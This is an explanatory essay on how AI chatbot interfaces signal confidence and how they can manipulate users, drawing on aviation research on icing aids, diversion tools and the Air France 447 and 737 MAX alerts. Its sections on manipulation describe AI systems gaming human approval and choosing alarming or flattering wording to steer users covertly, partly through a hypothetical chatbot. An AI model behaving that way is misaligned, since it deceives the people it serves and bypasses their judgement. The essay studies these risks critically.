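# How AI interfaces convey uncertainty and avoid manipulating their users

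## What an interface does between a person and an AI system

An interface is the part of a machine that a person sees, hears and handles. In a car, it is the wheel, the pedals and the dashboard. In an AI system, it is the wording of an answer, the labels and sources beside it, the buttons under it, the alerts, and the timing of the system's help. Designers choose some of these directly, while others, such as the tone of a reply, result from how a company trained the system.

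Two problems make interface design important. First, AI systems make mistakes, and users often have little besides the interface to help them judge whether an answer is wrong. Second, an interface that informs people can also push them towards a purchase, a belief or another half hour of conversation. Specialists in human factors engineering, who study how people work with machines such as aircraft and industrial plants, have worked on the first problem for decades. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define when this influence becomes manipulation.

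### One question, followed through a chatbot

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache. He opens a chatbot, a conversational program built on a language model (which is trained on text and produces text in reply), and types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" The design choices described below may well affect what he does next, though they don't change whether the drug is safe for him.

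He asked for this advice, but a pharmacy app could have offered it unasked as he put the packet in his basket. People judge the same chatbot guidance as useful or disruptive depending on when it arrives, according to earlier research cited in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026).

The wait for a reply affects him too. In that 2026 experiment, the length of the delay and the type of task changed how participants rated the quality of the replies, even though every reply came from the same underlying model. Their trust stayed high even when replies took 20 seconds. Some chatbots fill the pause with a display of "thinking", and participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) took the time spent on it as a sign of effort. Those who used an emotionally supportive version felt that the chatbot was pausing to think about them. But when people held free conversations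 with animated virtual agents in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made the agents seem less competent and less engaging. I think the setting may explain the conflict, because a silence is awkward in conversation but not before a written answer, though neither experiment tested that.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists features that make a language model look expert whether or not it is right, including assertive phrasing, a neat structure and citations. Users then mistake these features for signs of reliability. Length can have the same effect. People who lack expertise in a subject are also worse at judging the expertise of others, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers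 and Peters, 2025) suggests that they may be especially open to surface cues like a long answer or the absence of hedges.

It would help him to know how certain the answer is, but he probably won't be told, because models seldom express uncertainty unless asked. Steyvers and Peters attribute this partly to training. Companies tune models to the preferences of human raters, who tend to mark down answers that contain doubt. When models do put their confidence into words, they mostly overstate it, according to research summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A link to a medicines agency would let him check the answer, though he may take the link's presence as proof that the answer is sound.

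The interface shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the reply. If the company trains the model on these ratings, the user's approval helps shape later answers, and approval is an imperfect measure of accuracy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on human approval gives a system an incentive to win approval by any available means. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for the authoritative tone of wrong answers, since the tone may have fooled the raters. The reply may end with a follow-up question, such as an offer to draw up a pain-relief plan. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, such questions are among the human-like habits that raise a user's estimate of a model's competence, and they also keep the user in the conversation.

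### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence, in the sense used here, is the probability that a particular answer is right, as the system states or implies it. "I'm 85% sure" states a confidence. A flat "Yes, that's fine" implies one close to 100%. (Researchers can also derive a figure from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words, which need not match what it puts in its reply.)

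Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a chatbot shows 85% beside each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 points. If 95 were right, it would be underconfident by 10 points. Real systems show many different confidence figures, so researchers usually group answers with similar confidence into bands. They compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right, then average the gaps across bands.

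Good calibration alone is worth less than it sounds. Consider two systems, each of which gets 70 of 100 answers right:

| System | Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| B | 32.5% | 40 | 13 | 27 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, since 57 out of 60 is 95% and 13 out of 40 is 32.5%. But a user of system A learns only that about three answers in ten are wrong, not which ones. Suppose she has time to check 40 answers. With system B she checks the 40 low-confidence ones and catches 27 of the 30 mistakes. With system A she has to pick at random and catches 12 on average.

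System B differs from System A in discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity). A common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and System B scores about 0.86. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a set of multiple-choice questions where it was also overconfident.

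A system can also have the reverse problem, with perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This is easier to fix than system A's problem, at least for a designer with a record of past answers, who can relabel the 99% scores. Relabelling can't fix system A because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary users have no such record and will read "99%" as near certainty, so a display needs both good discrimination and good calibration.

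When models are compared, a higher discrimination score may reflect only greater skill at the task, because a model that is better at a task has more information for judging its own answers. Servajean and Servajean used a measure that corrects for this. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. All three models' ratings separated right from wrong answers, but less well than the available information allowed.

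### Reliance and appropriate trust

Reliance is acting on a system's output. Overreliance is acting on output that is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring output that is right. As an example of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. *Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, gives an example of underreliance in which paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

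Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A pilot may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, and the man with the headache may doubt the chatbot but take the pill anyway because the pharmacy is closed.

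This makes reliance hard to study. A researcher can count how often people accept wrong answers, but the count does not show whether they considered an answer before accepting it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to most current measures.

Appropriate trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See break it into three parts, which are similar to the ideas in the previous section. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when differences in the system's ability produce matching differences in trust. It is specific when it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, rather than to the product as a whole. Someone who gives every answer from system B the same 70% trust is right on average, but she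 trusts the 60 good answers too little and the 40 doubtful ones too much. She can avoid both errors if the display distinguishes the two groups and she adjusts her trust to match.

Designers can't assume that making people more suspicious of automation will help them catch its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures under one condition, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

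### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means giving them facts that bear on their decision. Persuading them, in the sense used here, means offering reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation is harder to define. The working definition for the cases that follow is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually covertly, rather than informing it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Persuasion and coercion are both open, though coercion works by removing every acceptable option but one. Deception is one kind of manipulation, since a planted false belief is a hidden influence, but other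 kinds involve no falsehood, such as playing on guilt or framing a choice so that one reading comes to mind first.

Susser and colleagues' account of nudges, which are small changes to the setting of a choice, applies directly to screens. A nutrition label does not manipulate people, because it is open and helps them think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly does manipulate diners, because it works through a bias they don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

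Carroll and colleagues wanted criteria that would also fit a machine, including one whose designers never meant it to manipulate anybody. They set out four:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about a mind, and that designers remain responsible.
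- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one definition, the person would have been better off had the system not acted.

The list of incentive, intent, covertness and harm is not meant as a checklist for manipulation, and each item has a weakness. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. Covertness depends on what the person must be unaware of, which could be the reasoning behind a reply, the training, or the fact that an AI system is running at all. Judging harm requires a view of what is good for people, and people will disagree about that on subjects such as politics.

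The criteria are hard to apply to an accurate warning phrased to frighten. Suppose the chatbot replies, "Stop. With your tablets, ibuprofen can damage your kidneys, and you may feel nothing until the harm is done," and this is true of his tablets.

A reader cannot tell incentive or intent from the wording alone. Raters may have rewarded urgent warnings during training, or the company may sell consultations with a doctor and the system may produce alarm mainly when there is one to sell. The warning does no harm if he skips the ibuprofen and rings a pharmacist, but it may do considerable harm if it frightens him into stopping his blood-pressure tablets as well. It does not seem covert, since he can see that it is meant to alarm him and can allow for that. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar view of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give no new information but still do not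 seem clearly manipulative.

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and on that view an open appeal to fear can qualify. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping and similar tactics are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation. That reply seems too quick, because knowing that a message aims to frighten does not always stop it from frightening. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper on defining the law's terms, calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns of cases where relying on it backfires.

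Still, on the hidden-influence view, the frightening warning is crude persuasion, and either of two changes would make it manipulation. One is a hidden reason for the wording. If the system chose alarming words because his past messages marked him as an anxious man who does what alarming messages tell him, he sees the words but not why they were chosen. The other is fear out of proportion to the risk. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real, which leaves you with a false impression. A chatbot could therefore pass a sentence-by-sentence check for accuracy and still manipulate its users.

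The more recent *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) keeps the emphasis on what is hidden but shifts it slightly, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Under this definition, the same warning is acceptable if it is meant to keep the man safe, but manipulative if it is meant to sell him a consultation.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation does its deepest damage to autonomy, because people cannot take account of an influence they don't know about. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a definition cannot settle whether manipulative technology actually deprives people of autonomy, because that is an empirical question. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to look at what users did in particular cases.

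### Why aviation is the comparison

So far the man and the chatbot have been discussing the same tablets. Common ground is what two parties to a conversation know, believe and understand each other to mean. If he types "my tablets" and the chatbot answers about a different drug, they have lost common ground, and the screen may not show it.

Pilots face versions of all these difficulties. An automatic system does much of the flying, the crew relies mainly on its displays to know what it is doing, and a misunderstanding can kill everyone on board. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. Her starting point was that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave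 the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are often the hardest parts of the job, and the operator now comes to them out of practice.

In their essay *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz draw four lessons for AI from her paper and from aviation.

The first problem is vigilance. Even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A user reading a chatbot's fortieth sound answer is in much the same position.

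The second is takeover. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. Sellen and Horvitz cite China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, whose crew relied on the autopilot of their Boeing 747 during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

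People are worse at taking over from an automatic system when their own skills have faded. Physical skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. Airlines use simulators to keep pilots in practice, but hardly anyone practises writing or diagnosis to prepare for a chatbot's mistakes.

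The last lesson concerns automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without question or fail to act because it raised no alert. The later published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* adds that AI advice affects people's judgement differently depending on whether it comes before they have formed their own view or afterwards, as a critique, and that they are unlikely to notice the effect. The remedies Sellen and Horvitz propose include well-calibrated confidence, with signs of uncertainty visible to the user.

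Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, even an attentive person who must check its decisions has "an impossible task". She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Language models do badly by that standard because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as fact.

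The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots train for years on a known aircraft, under rules that regulators enforce, while a chatbot's users may be anyone, asking about anything. Aviation also offers more lessons about uncertainty and shared understanding than about manipulation, because a chatbot's maker may gain when users grow fond of it or spend another hour with it, whereas an autopilot's maker gains nothing from either.

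## A cockpit icing aid that displayed its own confidence

The right response to ice on an aircraft depends on where the ice is. Ice on the wings can make them stall, meaning that air stops flowing smoothly over them and they lose much of their lift. The pilot then has to lower the nose. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back that normally holds the nose up by pushing the tail down. When the tailplane stalls, the nose drops and the pilot has to pull back. A pilot who confuses the two stalls makes matters worse, and Wood (2009), in *NASA video reveals icing’s affect on tailplanes*, stressed to private pilots that the recoveries are opposites.

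Pilots often have poor evidence for telling them apart. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of the 386 respondents said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. The researchers had sent out 6,407 forms, so the replies may not be typical. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they look only if they already suspect ice. The autopilot can also hide the effect of ice on the controls, an example of Bainbridge's hidden fault.

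The aircraft's own measurements may provide better evidence. In 1994, an ATR 72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after ice disrupted its roll control. Its flight recorder had logged 96 kinds of measurement, including the position of the control surfaces that roll the aircraft. Investigators used these to work out the cause, but the crew had no such analysis to help them in flight.

### How the icing aid worked

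Bragg and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Ohio State University, were designing a system that would use these measurements during flight. Its sensors record the aircraft's speed, its angle to the oncoming air, the positions of its controls, its engine power and the forces on the hinges of its control surfaces. Software calculates what these values should be without ice. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then uses the differences between the measured and expected values to estimate how badly ice is affecting the aircraft.

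This worked almost perfectly in simulation. Across 230 simulated flights, the estimate's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one only 0.31% of the time. Bragg and colleagues cautioned that this performance depended mainly on very accurate hinge measurements, which a real aircraft might not supply. Turbulence appeared to distort the results on test flights, and simulations showed that long waves of sinking air can slow an aircraft much as ice does. A working aid would therefore sometimes be wrong, and a pilot would need a way to know when to doubt it.

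### Confidence that changes with each case

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots do better when they can see an icing aid's confidence from moment to moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

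Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice, a statistically significant difference. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest that the display may have helped by discouraging pilots from persisting with a wrong response when the aid's confidence was low, even though low confidence doesn't show which response is right.

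An overall figure can't do this, because it is the same for good advice and bad. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time about whether ice is on the wing or the tail, and a pilot receives 100 pieces of advice. If she always follows it, she responds correctly 70 times. But she may feel that a 70% aid should be followed only part of the time, and so do the opposite of what it advises in a random 30% of cases. She then responds correctly only 58 times, because she follows 49 of the 70 right answers and rejects 9 of the 30 wrong ones.

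Now suppose the aid shows 90% confidence on 50 occasions and 50% on the other 50, and both figures are accurate. It is still right 70 times, but 25 of its 30 mistakes occur when it shows 50%, so the pilot knows to doubt it. Its advice is then no better than a coin toss, and she loses nothing by relying on other evidence, such as the feel of the controls. She can also prepare to change course if the aircraft does not respond. This only works if the aid has good discrimination as well as good calibration.

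Confidence displays do not help with every task, though. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) tested them on people choosing a Medicare prescription drug plan with a program that recommended one. Price showed the program's confidence in several ways, including facial expressions, but none changed people's trust or performance compared with having no confidence display. Price suggested that the type of task may matter, and argued that extra information cannot help people whose attention is fully taken up by comparing options.

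That explanation is incomplete, since a pilot landing in ice is busy too. But the pilot has only a few possible responses, and she soon learns from the aircraft's behavior whether she chose well. Someone comparing insurance plans has many more details to weigh, and in ordinary life may not discover a poor choice for months.

### Showing the problem or giving an order

Designers also have to choose between a status display, which shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilot, and a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in a 2001 experiment, which Bragg and colleagues also describe.

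They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, one had a command display, and a baseline group had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking a pilot would feel in the airframe or the controls. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

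Accurate information from either display improved performance, but inaccurate information from either made pilots perform worse than those with no aid. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, about 18% with an aid that gave accurate information, and 89% with one that gave inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful with command displays, and also when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

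By a rough calculation from those rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one. The required accuracy may be even higher, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less often and so be less prepared for its remaining mistakes.

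Bragg and colleagues point out that command displays save the crew the step from diagnosing the problem to choosing an action. Skipping that step could make these displays worse, because it is also a chance to catch a mistake. A pilot who sees "ice on tail" has to work out what to do about it, and may notice that the controls don't feel as they would with ice there. If the display instead says to pull back, the pilot can obey without forming any view about where the ice is.

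This argument for status displays depends on the aid being imperfect. If the aid were always right, pilots would only waste time by working out the response themselves. Sarter and Schroeder therefore concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability.

Bragg and colleagues were less definite. They thought a command display might be better for urgent problems such as a stall, even if it sometimes led to the wrong action, and a status display might be better when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot had more time. A stall caused by ice is urgent and a wrong response to it can be fatal, so their advice supports both displays in the case they were studying.

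### Weiser's cockpit

The computer scientist Mark Weiser wanted designers to rely less on messages. In *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, Litt (2025) retells a talk Weiser gave in 1992 at an MIT Media Lab event about software agents. The other participants were enthusiastic about agents, and the organisers had put a human "butler" on stage to represent one. Weiser opposed agents, and asked how a computer should help a pilot avoid a collision.

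Weiser preferred a cockpit that made pilots so aware of their surroundings that they would be as unlikely to fly into another aircraft as to try to walk through a wall. The alternative was a talking copilot that shouts "collision, go right and down!" when another aircraft gets too close. Litt illustrates Weiser's idea with the head-up display (the "HUD" of his title), a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that shows information such as the horizon and altitude. He sees the same idea in a spellchecker, which underlines a mistake in red without starting a conversation about it.

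Like a command display, the talking copilot tells the pilot what to do, but it does so aloud. Weiser's alternative is closer to a status display, but it helps the pilot understand the situation before there is a problem to diagnose. It is less clear what help the pilot should get if that understanding fails. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that issue commands to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close, which fits Bragg and colleagues' exception for urgent problems. Litt also thinks delegation may suit routine, predictable work such as flying straight and level, but that a pilot who has hit a flock of birds and must land in the Hudson River needs excellent instruments.

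### Helping pilots reason towards a decision

Weiser's example is an analogy, but Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a similar idea in *Beyond Recommendations*. They studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilot must choose another airport. They worried that a recommendation makes pilots reason backwards, starting from the answer and checking it for problems. They wanted to help pilots reason forwards, from the facts to a choice.

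The participants were 32 professional pilots in four groups of eight, each group using a different version of a tool on a tablet beside a flight simulator. Its recommendations came from a hand-tuned formula that scored airports on factors such as fuel, weather and runways. (This was not machine learning, but there were enough factors to make it hard to see why one airport scored higher than another.)

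The most revealing scenario was a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. A power cut closed Hamburg's airport, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other flights to Hamburg would also be heading for Hanover, and the tool did not consider traffic. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that it considered nothing beyond the information in its table. They then counted how many chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

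| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No tool | Table of facts about nearby airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No tool | Table with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | Table with possible problems highlighted | Table with up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

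Only the recommendations group differed significantly from the baseline. Its pilots were six times as likely as the baseline pilots to overlook traffic, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 39. The gap between the recommendations and continuous support groups was two pilots. Both pilots in the recommendations group who thought about traffic had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves, which is some further evidence for forward reasoning.

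Highlights could mislead pilots too. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a reasonable alternative to Hanover. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same runway information without the red and dismissed it as unimportant. Many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they also thought the runways were fine. A status display can therefore steer a decision through its colours without recommending anything.

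Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After an engine failure, pilots in all three groups with AI support decided faster than the baseline group, by averages of 85 to 119 seconds, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. In another scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, pilots with the combined version decided an average of 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

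According to Zhang and colleagues, this was because many pilots with the combined version had already planned for an urgent landing at Casablanca, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the airport from scratch. Preparation helped less in the other scenarios, because the aircraft flew on for the several minutes it took to deal with the engine failure, and the pilots flying to Hamburg had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

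In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was its quick overview of information they would otherwise collect from several places. Even the baseline version provided this overview. The pilots disagreed about recommendations, which 17 found helpful or wanted added and 11 rejected or found unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, although some objected to particular ones.

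### Whether pilots would use confidence in an emergency

These experiments were small and took place in simulators. Pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study worked alone, whereas an airline crew has two pilots who can question each other's decisions. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, 16 of the 20 approaches involved ice, so the pilots had reason to expect it, but pilots in the earlier survey described their worst real encounters as sudden. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how pilots respond to a display they are watching for than of how they respond to one that surprises them.

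Pilots have raised the more basic objection that an emergency is the wrong time to decide how far to trust a machine. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two early designs for a diversion tool, one that highlighted possible problems and one that ranked airports. All three said they would need to be able to rely on the tool before using it. One said that if he had to worry about what it might have missed, "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself".

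Three interviews about a mock-up are weak evidence against McGuirl and Sarter's finding that 15 pilots who saw changing confidence information did better under pressure. The tasks also differed, since a single confidence level for an icing warning is easier to take in than the reliability of a dozen facts about each of several airports.

Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the objection. One of the pilots had made only four or five diversions in twelve years, and said he would need to use a tool in everyday situations before he would use it in abnormal ones. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had 28 approaches to get used to theirs. Storath and colleagues suggest building trust during normal flight, so pilots learn the tool's strengths and limits before they need it. Zhang and colleagues later tested this idea in the form of continuous support.

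Pilots who knew the tool well would still have a legal reason to defer to it. Another pilot told Storath and colleagues that if something went wrong, he could show a judge a screenshot of the officially certified advice he had followed. A pilot who overruled the same advice would not have that defence, even if the display had shown low confidence.

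## Air France 447 and the rules for cockpit alerts

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew was cruising at night on autopilot when the speed readings failed, whereas the pilots in the icing experiments had reason to expect trouble.

Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to work out what the pilots saw and heard, and published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

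### What the crew saw and heard

The A330 calculates its speed from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them, and the measured pressure fell. At 2:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed that much.

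The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier. The less experienced of the two remaining co-pilots took manual control, and his colleague began looking for the cause. The computers use speed to correct the altitude reading, so the displayed altitude had also dropped, by about 330 feet. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, perhaps partly to regain that height, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

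The computers had detected inconsistent speeds and switched to a different way of handling the pilot's commands. Normally an A330 will not stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but that protection was now off. The cockpit's message screen listed consequences such as the loss of this protection and of the autopilot, but not their cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could make a crew fear flying too fast.

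Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the pilots said, "we've lost the speeds". But neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which the crew turns off the remaining automatic aids and sets known values for pitch and thrust.

One of those aids was the flight director, a command display like the one in the icing experiments. It uses a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display to show which way to steer. The bars vanished when the computers no longer had two valid sources of data, and came back automatically when the computers had two again. The autopilot, by contrast, stays off until a pilot presses a button.

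Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. At 2:10:26 they returned and commanded a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 they commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute for almost a minute. Only a text label showed that their meaning had changed. The BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow them. It also thought the bars were more believable because they had disappeared and come back, since a pilot could assume that any bars on the screen must be valid.

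The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. The BEA calculated that it should have lasted longer. The warning sounds when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) passes a threshold that depends on speed. The falsely low speed readings raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, and the warning stopped.

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A synthetic voice repeated "stall", followed by a noise like a cricket, and a red light came on that many other emergencies also trigger. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. A separate alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and an arrow on the speed display briefly indicated acceleration because the speed readings were recovering. By about 2:11:06, all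 three speed displays were correct. The original fault had lasted about a minute, but the aircraft was now stalling.

### How silence came to look like safety

The stall warning stopped just after the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, far deeper in the stall than when the warning began.

The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to give reliable readings. On the A330, when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning cannot sound. Airbus designed the system this way partly to prevent spurious warnings. But in a deep stall, air reaches the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed can drop below 60 knots while the aircraft is falling.

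This reversed the meaning of the stall warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, made the readings valid and restarted the warning, while raising it made them invalid and stopped the warning. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and on at least two of those occasions the pilot responded by pulling the nose up.

An alarm usually stops because the danger is over, so pilots have good reason to assume that it is. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped because the computers had no usable data. A separate "stall warning unavailable" message would have distinguished the two cases. The BEA suggested that it might help to keep the stall warning working permanently in some conditions where speed readings fail.

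The reversal did not cause the stall, though, and may not have decided the outcome. The crew had already failed to act on 54 seconds of accurate warning, and by the time the captain was trying to understand the situation, the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft. The warning's starts and stops still made his task harder, because he had not seen how the stall began.

### The pilots, their training and the known fault

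The pilot's inputs turned a temporary instrument fault into a stall. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds without any stick input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in altitude. The pilot never told his colleague what he was trying to do. His colleague told him several times to descend but gave him no target, and then turned back to the fault.

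The captain had left the cockpit without giving instructions for the storm zone ahead or saying in front of both co-pilots which of them was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced one took the lead, but neither acknowledged the change.

The co-pilots' training did not help. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where the A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold. They had practised approaching a stall at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Their exercise for unreliable airspeed readings was set just after take-off, and some Air France pilots said it produced no warning messages, whereas the real failure produced a stream of them.

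Air France and Airbus also knew that ice could block the probes. Air France had begun fitting a different model, and modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. Regulators and the companies considered the remaining risk under control because crews had a procedure for losing the speed readings. But when the BEA examined reports from 17 similar events, it found that crews had rarely used the procedure. Many had also thought the stall warning did not fit their situation.

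Those other crews had much the same displays and did not crash, so the interface alone cannot explain the accident. But they also doubted the warning, which makes it hard to blame the Air France 447 crew alone for ignoring it. The BEA concluded that the warning's design and airlines' pilot training did not reliably produce the expected response.

### The 737 MAX alert that did not work

An alert can also be silent because it never worked. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and an "AOA DISAGREE" message meant to tell the crew when the sensors' readings conflicted. A conflict mattered because an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down based on one sensor. False readings triggered MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, which killed 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) later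 reviewed the aircraft and put MCAS's dependence on a single sensor first on its list of safety issues.

The disagreement alert did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, although the aircraft's certification included it as a standard feature. According to Business Jet Traveler, this figure comes from the House Transportation Committee's final report, which also found that Boeing had failed to disclose the problem.

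Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, found that Boeing had not correctly enabled the alert during development. The software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 but did not plan to fix it until 2020.

It is unclear how much the alert would have helped in the air. It would have shown pilots that the sensors disagreed, but not which one was wrong or that MCAS was moving the aircraft's tail surfaces. Pilots could hardly have connected the alert to MCAS, since Boeing had hidden the system's existence from them, according to the House report quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The Indonesian investigators pointed to a more practical loss for maintenance staff, who lacked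 a clue to the fault because the crew of a flight with a badly calibrated sensor had no message to report.

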